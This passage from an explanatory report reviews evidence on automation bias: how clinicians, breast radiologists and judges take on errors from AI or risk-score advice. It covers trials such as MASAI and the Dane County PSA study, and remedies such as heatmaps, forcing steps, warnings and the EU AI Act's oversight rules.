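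| Source of the predictions | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from clinicians' accuracy of 73% without AI. Heatmaps for the biased models highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, which is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

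Heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points of lost accuracy, with a 95% interval running from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. They may have helped a little, but they did not come close to undoing the harm. They raised accuracy about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased ones, so there is no sign that they helped clinicians tell good predictions from bad. The experiment was an online survey of clinicians who treat patients but do not read X-rays for a living.

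Explanations did not help specialists much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review also describes a test of three kinds of explanation on 118 non-experts. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the AI to change its answer, scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Greater trust is an improvement only if it is justified, and those ratings don't show whether anyone caught more of the AI's mistakes.

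### Why heatmaps helped in one mammography experiment

Heatmaps reduced errors on altered grades by a third to a half in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. Several differences between that experiment and the others could explain the conflicting results, and researchers could test each one.

The heatmaps may have contradicted the wrong grades, because the researchers presumably altered only the grades and not the maps. In the JAMA experiment, the heatmaps accurately showed what a bad model had used, and clinicians had to work out for themselves that bones are a poor guide to pneumonia. A study could test this by including both grades that researchers had altered and grades that the AI itself had got wrong. If heatmaps helped only with the altered grades, they would be of little use in a hospital, where all the errors are the AI's own.

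Another possible reason is that breast radiologists know what a tumour looks like and where to expect one, whereas a hospital doctor may not know what a good heatmap for pneumonia should highlight. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Researchers could test this idea by showing the same biased predictions to chest radiologists and hospital doctors. The mammography results reported by AuntMinnieEurope don't fit it well. The least experienced radiologists gained most from the heatmaps, which cut how often they followed a wrong grade shown first from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced still made a biased decision in about one altered case in six. But each group had only two radiologists.

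The order of the sessions may also matter, since the heatmaps seem to have come last. The neurosurgeons also saw them last and gained almost nothing, but their figures are averaged over all the scans, which could hide a benefit on the few that the AI got wrong. An experiment that varied the order and reported right and wrong predictions separately would show whether the order matters and whether heatmaps help when the AI is wrong.

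### Making people think before they accept

An explanation can't help someone who doesn't study it. A cognitive forcing function is a step added at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a pause to reconsider before making a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted it to AI advice in three ways in *To Trust or to Think*.

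- Commit first: the person answers before seeing the AI's suggestion, as in two-step reading.
- Wait: the person sees a message that the AI is processing the image, and the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
- Ask: the suggestion stays hidden until the person clicks a button to see it.

The researchers tested these forcing steps on 199 people recruited online. Each question showed a photograph of a meal and asked which ingredient was highest in carbohydrates and what to replace it with. Participants chose their answers from lists of about ten. A simulated AI named an ingredient, suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation straight away, some went through one of the steps, and some had no AI.

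| Correct choice of the ingredient to remove | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| The same, with a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

This experiment included an unaided baseline, which many of the others lack. On the questions the AI got wrong, showing its answer at once lowered accuracy by 41 points, and showing it after a forcing step lowered it by 22, so the forcing steps removed about half the loss. People followed the AI's wrong choice 64% of the time without a forcing step and 48% with one. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

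Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, at 57% against 56%, so the forcing steps must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The table implies that people got about 72% of those questions right when they saw the answer at once and 67% when they went through a forcing step. A loss of 5 points on correct suggestions and a gain of 19 on wrong ones cancel out when the AI is wrong about a fifth of the time. If the AI had been wrong on one question in ten, the forcing steps would have lowered overall accuracy by two or three points. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that forcing steps make most sense where accepting an AI's error does far more harm than missing a correct answer.

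The paper's evidence for its often-cited finding that people dislike the designs that protect them is mostly a correlation. People who liked or trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong, which could also mean that people who rely on an AI more like it more. When people rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, the average was 3.62 with a forcing step and 3.78 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did rate the forcing versions as significantly more complex.

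Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two halves, using a short questionnaire on how much they enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps made both halves much better at spotting the right ingredient to remove. Only the half who enjoyed effort more became significantly better at the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. They got 11% of these questions right with a forcing step and 2% without, while the other half got 6% and 3%.

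It is unclear how far this carries over to experts. The radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment had to click a button to see each suggested grade, which is the "ask" design, and they clicked it in 84% of cases. When the suggested grade was wrong, they still graded only 28% of cases correctly. No group saw the grades automatically, so we can't tell whether the button helped. In Fogliato and colleagues' study of veterinary radiologists, committing first helped by only about four points when the AI was wrong.

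### Confidence scores

A confidence score should help the reviewer recognize when to be suspicious. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, with two errors among the 80 cases it scores high and eight among the 20 it scores low. With the values used earlier, a gain of 5 points when the AI is right and a loss of 30 when it is wrong, showing its answer helps on balance only where its error rate is below 14%. The reviewer should therefore see the AI's answer on the high-scoring cases, where its error rate is 2.5%, but not on the low-scoring ones, where it is 40%.

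Showing her all 100 answers with their scores has the same effect only if she almost ignores the low-scoring answers. A hospital that knows the scores are reliable could hide them. In either case, two errors have high scores, and she is less likely to question those errors than she would be if she saw no scores.

Experiments give little reason to think that people use confidence scores as intended. In one version of the meal task, the AI's percentage confidence appeared whenever the AI was unsure. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this version and one that showed only the explanation. In the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the predictions that lowered radiologists' accuracy were those in the middle of the range, where the AI was uncertain and the radiologists should have relied on their own reading.

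People may also pay more attention to a label than to a number, which would explain why the red triangle swayed the veterinary radiologists even though they could see the exact score.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* provides more favourable evidence. The measures were heatmaps and a display of the AI's certainty, and the test set had 200 mammograms, about half with cancer. The researchers cropped each image around a single mass that a radiologist had already graded 4. A second opinion should be most useful for judging a known mass, and the AI could not cause radiologists to overlook the mass by failing to mark it. Average performance can also improve even if radiologists make more errors on the cases the AI gets wrong.

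Readers can also easily misread the score. In his commentary on training, Pesapane points out that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. An AI can be good at ranking patients by level of suspicion even if its scores are far from true probabilities, so a reader who treats them as probabilities will give them the wrong weight.

### Warnings and training

A general warning that the AI makes mistakes is the easiest remedy to apply, but the evidence that it works is poor. Skitka and colleagues warned student participants that the aid could fail, and the students still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice from a system they knew to be unreliable.

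Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested attitudes directly in the other part of their experiment. Before grading the mammograms, radiologists watched a video in which experts on medical AI described its strengths, its weaknesses or both, or they watched no video. The four groups did not differ significantly in their errors. The groups were as small as those in the test of explanations, so this test too could have missed a modest effect. But the AI's suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists' grades, and the short video did not visibly change that influence.

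A reviewer who gets a general warning learns that some of the AI's answers are wrong, but not which ones. If she discounts them all, she loses some of the benefit of the correct ones, and the work of Agarwal and colleagues suggests that radiologists already give an AI's opinion too little weight.

Information about where a particular AI fails should be more useful, because the reviewer can reserve her suspicion for those cases. There is some hint of this in the Strasbourg experiment, but all the second readers had read the summary of the AI's typical mistakes, so the experiment tested the labelling of the marks and not the summary. The review by Berger and colleagues also provides indirect evidence for feedback on each answer.

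Professional recommendations go beyond this evidence. Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, recommends targeted training and explainable AI for breast imaging. Pesapane proposes nine skills for trainee radiologists, among them treating a heatmap as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance. He also wants them to notice when they are reading faster than usual, because automation bias, unlike tiredness, can't be felt. If he is right, a radiologist could know about automation bias and still not recognise it in her own reading of an image.

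The skills are sensible, but neither Pesapane nor Conti reports a trial of the training they propose. Such a trial would be simple to design. Researchers would train a randomly chosen half of a group of readers, then compare the two halves on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, with some unaided readings as a baseline. They would also need to retest the readers months later, since a lesson about an AI's errors may fade during a long run of correct answers.

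### Awareness as a legal duty

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act rely partly on overseers being aware of automation bias. They apply to high-risk systems, which include certain uses of AI in areas such as justice, public benefits and biometric identification. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

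These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

None of the experiments above shows that awareness alone makes people catch more of an AI's errors, and the tests of warnings and videos suggest it has little or no effect. Article 14 requires more than awareness, including the power to override an output, without which no check can work. But it includes no test of whether overseers catch errors. A provider could meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, which is close to what Skitka's students were given.

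For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database, Article 14 goes further and requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. As in blinded double reading, the two people check separately from each other, but here both start from the match the machine proposed. If a false match is a close lookalike, both may accept it because the faces are hard to tell apart and because the machine has put them side by side.

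If each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both could confirm as many as 20% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The second verifier might then add very little, even though the record would show two separate approvals.

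## Whether the effect appears in real breast screening

In the mammography experiments where readers copied an AI's errors, the AI was often wrong on a third or more of the cases, and in several test sets at least half of the women had cancer. No hospital would keep software with that error rate, and fewer than one woman in 100 who is screened has cancer. Even if all the results are correct, the effect may not harm many patients.

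### What an enriched test set changes

Readers are less alert when cancer is rare. The radiologists studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found more cancers in a cancer-enriched set than other radiologists had found in the same images during ordinary screening. A missing AI mark can make a reader miss a cancer only if she would have found it alone. If readers in ordinary screening would find only 30 of every 100 cancers the AI misses, missing marks can't lower their detection rate for those cancers by more than 30 percentage points, so the 32-point loss in the eye-tracking experiment couldn't occur there.

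Trust, by contrast, probably makes the AI's influence larger in real screening than in experiments. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and eight women in every 1,000 have cancer, which is about 40 cancers a year. If the AI misses one in ten, she encounters four of its misses a year, and she learns only of those that she or a colleague catches or that come to light later. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment encountered 14 misses in 60 cases. A long run of good advice gives her more reason to rely on the AI than they had.

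Real screening also differs from a reader study because a miss can harm a patient, and a radiologist who fears that should be slower to dismiss a doubtful spot. The harm depends on the tumour and on how soon the woman returns. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's output, the number of invasive cancers they found fell from 134 to 119 for tumours up to 15 mm, and from 134 to 128 for larger ones. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that Iris Chen and colleagues at UCLA found the few cancers an AI missed were mostly small. They conclude that radiologists can probably trust its low-risk results in an annual programme. That argument is weaker in Sweden, where most women wait 18 to 24 months between screens.

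The objection therefore means that the influence could be larger or smaller in real screening than in the experiments, but not that it is absent. The better experiments compared readers with and without AI on the same cancers that the AI had missed, and it is hard to see why a missing mark would reassure people only in a laboratory.

The number of patients affected depends on how rare cancer is and how often the AI fails. Among 100,000 women, about 800 have cancer. If the AI misses 80 of them and its influence lowers readers' detection of those cancers by 32 percentage points, readers will miss about 26 cancers that they would have found alone. The programme still finds more cancers overall if the AI helps readers find more than 26 extra cancers among the other 720, but only data from screening can show whether it does.

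### Computer-aided detection in the United States

In the United States, regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) software, insurers paid for it, and more than four in five screening facilities adopted it. Pesapane recalls that studies of hundreds of thousands of women then did not find the expected benefit.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) summarises one of the best-known studies of computer-aided detection (CAD), by Fenton and colleagues. After CAD was introduced, detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread from where they began, rose by 34%, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms. Chance could explain that rise (p = 0.09), and detection of invasive cancers did not increase. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them is of doubtful benefit. Other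 studies found that CAD increased false positives and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

The software may have been too weak. The tool in the UK trial averaged roughly two marks per case. At that rate, a radiologist who screens 1,000 women sees about 2,000 marks, although fewer than ten of the women have cancer. She gets used to dismissing marks and dismisses some of the correct ones too.

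Radiologists may also have relied too much on the software, as readers seem to have done in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues when CAD left cancers unmarked. If the same happened in American clinics, CAD helped radiologists find some invasive cancers and led them to miss others, leaving the total almost unchanged. The total would also have stayed about the same if CAD had no effect on invasive cancers, so the detection rate alone cannot show which happened. Pesapane puts much of the blame on how radiologists evaluated CAD, deployed it and read mammograms with it, but he offers no data to separate these problems from faults in the software.

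Newer software provides a rough test of whether over-reliance was the main reason CAD failed. If it was, a better system should also give disappointing results, since radiologists have more reason to trust it.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, ran at four sites in south-west Sweden. After a radiographer took a woman's images, a computer assigned her at random to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

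In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score would cover about a tenth of all mammograms. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. Radiologists saw the score in their list of cases and again beside the images, so they knew it before forming a view. For scores of 8 to 10 only, they could also see marks on suspicious spots, after first reading the images without them. Radiologists therefore used the score as in concurrent reading and the marks as in two-step reading, except that they did not have to record a first decision. They were told to recall women in the highest 1% of scores unless the AI was obviously wrong.

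Lång and colleagues chose this design partly "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew that a woman's risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was high. ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial, instead hid the AI's output until the consensus discussion.

The first analysis covered about 80,000 women. Screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, with a false positive rate of 1.5% in both. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Results in the AI group varied widely by score.

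| AI's score | Radiologists reading | Women screened | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |

Lång and colleagues write that access to the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate did not change. That rate would reveal commission errors on healthy women but not omission errors, since a radiologist who sees a score of 2, searches less carefully and misses a tumour does not add a false positive. The researchers warn that over-reliance could grow with time.

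Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with low scores. These women may have had almost no detectable cancer, or single radiologists may have missed some of it after seeing a reassuring score. The number of cancers found doesn't show which explanation is right. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expected radiologists who read a low-risk list to become less sensitive, as a trade-off for recalling fewer healthy women.

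Automation bias may do less harm when only one person reads each mammogram. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated several ways of using AI and found that automation bias worsened performance with multiple readers but improved it with a single reader. A likely reason is that two readers who follow the same AI stop catching each other's errors, while a single reader has no such check to lose and gains by following an AI that is usually right.

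Detection rates have also been higher with AI in other countries. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, with fewer false positives. It also cites a German study of 463,094 women, in which the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither programme assigned women to AI screening at random.

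### Why interval cancers matter most

Screening records do not show a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist miss. If the tumour grows quickly, it may be diagnosed before the next screen, as an interval cancer. A rise in shared misses should therefore increase the number of interval cancers, even while the detection rate looks good.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported interval cancer rates for all 105,934 women in the trial. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had planned to show only that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the trial narrowly met that test.

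ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The confidence interval also includes an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't show that interval cancers fell. It does give good evidence that the AI group, with far fewer readings, did not do much worse. Fewer of the AI group's interval cancers were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer were larger than 20 mm or otherwise locally advanced (38 against 48). This is encouraging, but the researchers present these comparisons only as descriptive.

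The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is easier to misread because about two-thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have caused symptoms. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the higher detection rate alone would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. According to the position paper, most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. A drop in interval cancers would be stronger evidence that earlier detection had spared women a later diagnosis.

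Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of shared misses, because many were invisible at screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists judged that 37 of the women (31%) had visible signs of cancer on their mammograms. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* classed 17% of 46 interval cancers as plain misses and another 22% as showing small but significant signs.

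At the Swiss rate, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group would have been visible at screening. If the AI led radiologists to miss eight more cancers that then surfaced between screens, but helped them find eight others that would have done so, the interval cancer rate would not change. A missed slow-growing tumour could also go undetected until the next screening round and never be counted as an interval cancer.

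### General radiologists in the United States

In July 2026 *Radiology* published an American study in which AI seemed to bring general radiologists up to the level of breast imaging specialists. McCabe, Louis and colleagues had presented its main results at a conference in 2025, in *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*. They compared 577,742 mammograms read by 60 general radiologists and 35 specialists at 109 sites, before and after the sites adopted AI. McCabe works for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

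The new workflow changed two things at once. While reading, radiologists saw boxes around suspicious spots, with a category of suspicion. If a radiologist did not recall a woman whose mammogram the AI had flagged as suspicious, the software could send the mammogram to a breast imaging expert, a step the company calls a Safeguard Review.

| | General radiologists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 before AI | 3.76 | 4.47 |
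| Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | 4.99 | 4.76 |

Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. This rise was significant, but the small rise among specialists was not. On these adjusted figures, general radiologists recalled about 13 more women per 1,000 and found 1.2 more cancers. Roughly one in 11 of the additional recalls therefore found a cancer, compared with fewer than one in 25 of their usual recalls.

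Women were not assigned at random, and the two periods covered different months, so cancer may have been more common in the later period. The specialists' results are a partial check on this. If cancer had been more common, they should have found many more cancers too, but their detection rate rose by only about 6%.

Radiologists in the earlier period were using older CAD tools, and detection improved after better software replaced them. This is evidence against over-reliance being the main reason CAD failed, but it isn't conclusive, because the Safeguard Review was introduced at the same time and could account for part of the gain. According to Hall, the researchers also acknowledge that radiologists knew about the review and may have changed how readily they recalled women.

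The Safeguard Review prompts another look at a mammogram only when the AI found it suspicious and the radiologist did not. If the AI finds nothing and the radiologist agrees, nobody looks again. Hall reports that the researchers had no data on interval cancers or false negatives, so they couldn't measure what happened to women cleared this way.

Pesapane compares the study by McCabe and colleagues with the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, and attributes their opposite results to the human reader. A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different sets of cancers. Taib and colleagues reported the fall in sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed, while McCabe and colleagues counted all the cancers that radiologists found, most of which an AI good enough for clinical use will have flagged.

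### What a trial average can hide

People and AI systems with similar overall accuracy can miss different cancers. Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues in the Netherlands, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), found that AI missed some cancers that people flagged and detected a similar number that people missed. If radiologists always followed the AI, they would miss about as many cancers as they do without it, but in different women.

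The MASAI trial showed a clear net gain, but a similar effect could still have occurred within it. The table covers 1,000 women with cancer and assumes, for illustration, that the AI flags 900 of them. The totals in both AI columns match the sensitivity the trial measured.

| Cancers found (invented split) | Standard double reading | With AI, no loss on its misses | With AI, large loss on its misses |
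|---|---|---|---|
| 900 that the AI flags | 702 | 769 | 788 |
| 100 that the AI does not flag | 36 | 36 | 17 |
| All 1,000 | 738 | 805 | 805 |

In the last column, radiologists find 17 of the 100 cancers the AI misses, while standard reading would have found 36. This loss of 19 percentage points is about twice the 9.6-point gain on the cancers the AI flags. The programme still finds 67 more cancers overall because flagged cancers are nine times as common. A screening service could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would be wrong to conclude that its radiologists were still a good check on the AI.

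MASAI's records could help separate the two columns. The researchers never ran the AI on the control group's mammograms, but they plan to keep the trial's images for later analysis. If they ran the original version of the AI on the control images, they could compare women with low scores in both groups and count how many cancers in each were found at screening and how many were found later. The comparison would still measure the combined effect of seeing a low score and having one radiologist instead of two.

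The numbers would also be small. If the AI fails to flag one cancer in ten, each group has only about 40 such cancers. Based on the figures in the last column, radiologists would have found about 14 of them in the control group and seven in the AI group, a difference that chance could produce. Finding out whether the effect occurs in real screening would probably take several trials, analysed together.

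## Judges shown a risk score

Radiologists learn about some of their mistakes when follow-up tests clear healthy women or missed tumours grow. A judge who jails a defendant needlessly doesn't find out, because nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Many judges now see an algorithm's risk estimate when they make these decisions. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that many US states use algorithms to predict whether defendants will misbehave before trial, and that some courts use similar tools at sentencing.

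The tools that give judges risk scores are simpler than mammography software. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, finds that most use older statistical formulas rather than machine learning. The review cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, compared with 0.85 for the AI in the chest X-ray experiment. A score from such a tool is weak evidence, so it should usually change a judge's mind only a little.

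### What the tools give a judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is designed for the first hearing after an arrest, when a judge sets the terms of release. It rates the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime on separate six-level scales, and it flags whether the risk of violent crime is high. The formula uses age and criminal record but not race or gender. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second formula turns these scores into a recommendation that the judge either require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

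COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, is a broader tool that Wisconsin's prison and probation staff use. Its report has three bars that rate, from 1 to 10, the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of a violent crime. At sentencing, the judge receives the COMPAS report attached to the presentence report, a background document on the offender.

Both settings involve concurrent reading, because the judge has the output before she announces a decision and the court records only that decision. The PSA's recommendation resembles a BI-RADS grade because it is about the decision the judge has to make, whereas the COMPAS bars don't indicate how long a sentence should be.

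### Judges and arbitrary numbers

Experienced lawyers and judges anchor on numbers that carry no information. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked legal experts to choose a sentence after considering a prosecutor's demand. The experts' sentences moved towards the demand even when they knew it was random, including when they had thrown the dice themselves.

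In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe a version of the experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. That difference is more than a third of the 22-month gap between the demands.

These experiments used invented cases, and the anchor was a number of months, the same unit as the sentence. A risk score of 7 out of 10 doesn't translate as directly into a decision, so it may influence judges less. Judges may also have other anchors already. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but in practice relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. For such a judge, a risk score would be an alternative to the prosecutor's opinion more than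 to her own.

A tool can change a judge's decision in at least two ways besides anchoring. It may tell her something true about the defendant's risk that she would have missed or misjudged, which should make her decision more accurate. Its recommendation may also protect her from blame, because if she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the official tool advised it. Like anchoring, this protection can make decisions more or less accurate.

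### Errors that leave no record

To measure whether judges adopt a risk score's errors, a researcher has to know when the score was wrong. Court records show whether a released defendant missed a hearing, but not whether a detained defendant would have missed one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a tool recommends detention for 100 defendants, of whom 30 would miss court if released and 70 would not. The table shows how a judge might rule on them with and without seeing the recommendation.

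| 100 defendants (invented numbers) | Without the tool | With the tool | Do the records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, came to court | 45 | 30 | Yes |
| Released, missed court | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Detained, would have missed court | 15 | 20 | No |
| Detained, would have come to court | 25 | 40 | No |

The tool looks useful in the court's records because missed hearings fall from 15 to 10. But in preventing those five, the judge also detained 15 more people who would have come to court anyway, and the court has no record of those mistakes.

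The released defendants' behavior is not a reliable guide to what the detained ones would have done. In the example, a quarter of the released defendants missed court. Applying that rate to the 60 defendants detained with the tool's help gives 15 who would have missed court if released, but the true number is 20. The judge had detained some of them because of information the tool did not have, such as what they said at the hearing.

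A randomised trial solves part of the problem. If chance decides when the judge sees the recommendation, both groups of cases should contain about the same number of people who would come to court if released, which is 70 in the example. Nobody knows that number, but it cancels out:

extra needless detentions = successful releases without the tool − successful releases with it

Here that is 45 − 30, or 15, so the tool's influence is 15 out of 70, or about 21 percentage points. The trial can measure the 15 but not the 70, so it can show how many errors the tool added but not how often the judge or the tool is wrong.

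Sentencing is harder to study than bail because a sentence may not show whether the judge expects the person to reoffend. She may imprison someone she thinks will never reoffend, as punishment or to deter others.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score, for two and a half years, with research led by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. Half of the eligible defendants had a PSA at their first court appearance in custody, according to the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Greiner and colleagues, 2020), found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women, and stricter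 with men whom it rated as risky.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) later asked whether the PSA made the decisions more accurate, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts for 1,891 first arrests.

| What the PSA recommended | Judge set cash bail, PSA hidden | Judge set cash bail, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
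| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA, but the PSA seems to have moved decisions in opposite directions. With the PSA, the judge demanded cash bail about eight percentage points more often when it recommended cash bail and about three points less often when it didn't. Chance would rarely produce the first difference but could well produce the second.

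The judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 76% of cases with it, so most of the agreement did not depend on the judge seeing the recommendation. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the judge rejected 30% of the recommendations, but on the counts above, that is the rate of disagreement when the judge had not seen the recommendation. When the judge had seen it, the rate was about 24%.

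The PSA did not significantly change how often the judge made the wrong decision, whether the outcome measured was missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. In cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, there was also no significant change in how often the judge correctly overruled that recommendation.

The PSA could sway decisions without detectably changing the error rate, as a rough calculation shows. The eight-point rise amounts to about 28 extra demands for cash bail, and the three-point fall to about 21 fewer. If three in four of the people affected would have stayed out of trouble, the 28 extra demands would add 21 needless ones and prevent seven mistaken releases, for 14 more errors. The 21 fewer demands would remove 16 needless ones and allow five mistaken releases, for 11 fewer errors. That leaves a net three more errors in 948 cases, far too few to detect.

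This calculation assumes that defendants carry the same risk whatever the PSA recommends, which is unlikely. If its recommendations track risk at all, the changes should have done somewhat better than calculated. The trial's result is consistent with either a small gain or a small loss.

Harvard Gazette reports that a single judge made all the decisions in the trial, so the result may reflect that judge more than judges in general. The judge saw the PSA in half of the cases and could have learned to predict it in the others, which would shrink the measured effect. The analysis also covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial. The Access to Justice Lab finished its final report for the county in January 2024, but the 2025 paper uses the interim data.

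The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, calling for cash bail in 36% of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have led to substantially more needless cash bail. They preferred the judge's own decisions if needless cash bail is at least about as bad as a mistaken release. They favoured showing the PSA only for defendants with many risk factors, which would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, which was harsher than the judge too.

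### A recommendation without new information

Kentucky's courts changed what judges saw when setting bail, which helps to separate the effect of information from the other two effects. Until June 2011, judges saw a risk score and no recommendation, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). From then on, they also saw a recommendation, but only if the score was below a cut-off.

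Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied how a recommendation affects judges' decisions separately from the prediction behind it. In cases near the margin, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40%, even though the predictions had not changed and judges knew nothing more about the defendant. The red triangle in the veterinary experiment swayed radiologists in a similar way.

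Albright suggests that recommendations reduce judges' liability, so mistakes do them less harm. This is plausible because the public hears about released defendants who commit crimes but never about detained defendants who wouldn't have. The result would also fit anchoring, since the recommendation gives the judge an answer, while the score gave only a number. Or judges may have learned from the recommendation what level of risk the state considered acceptable.

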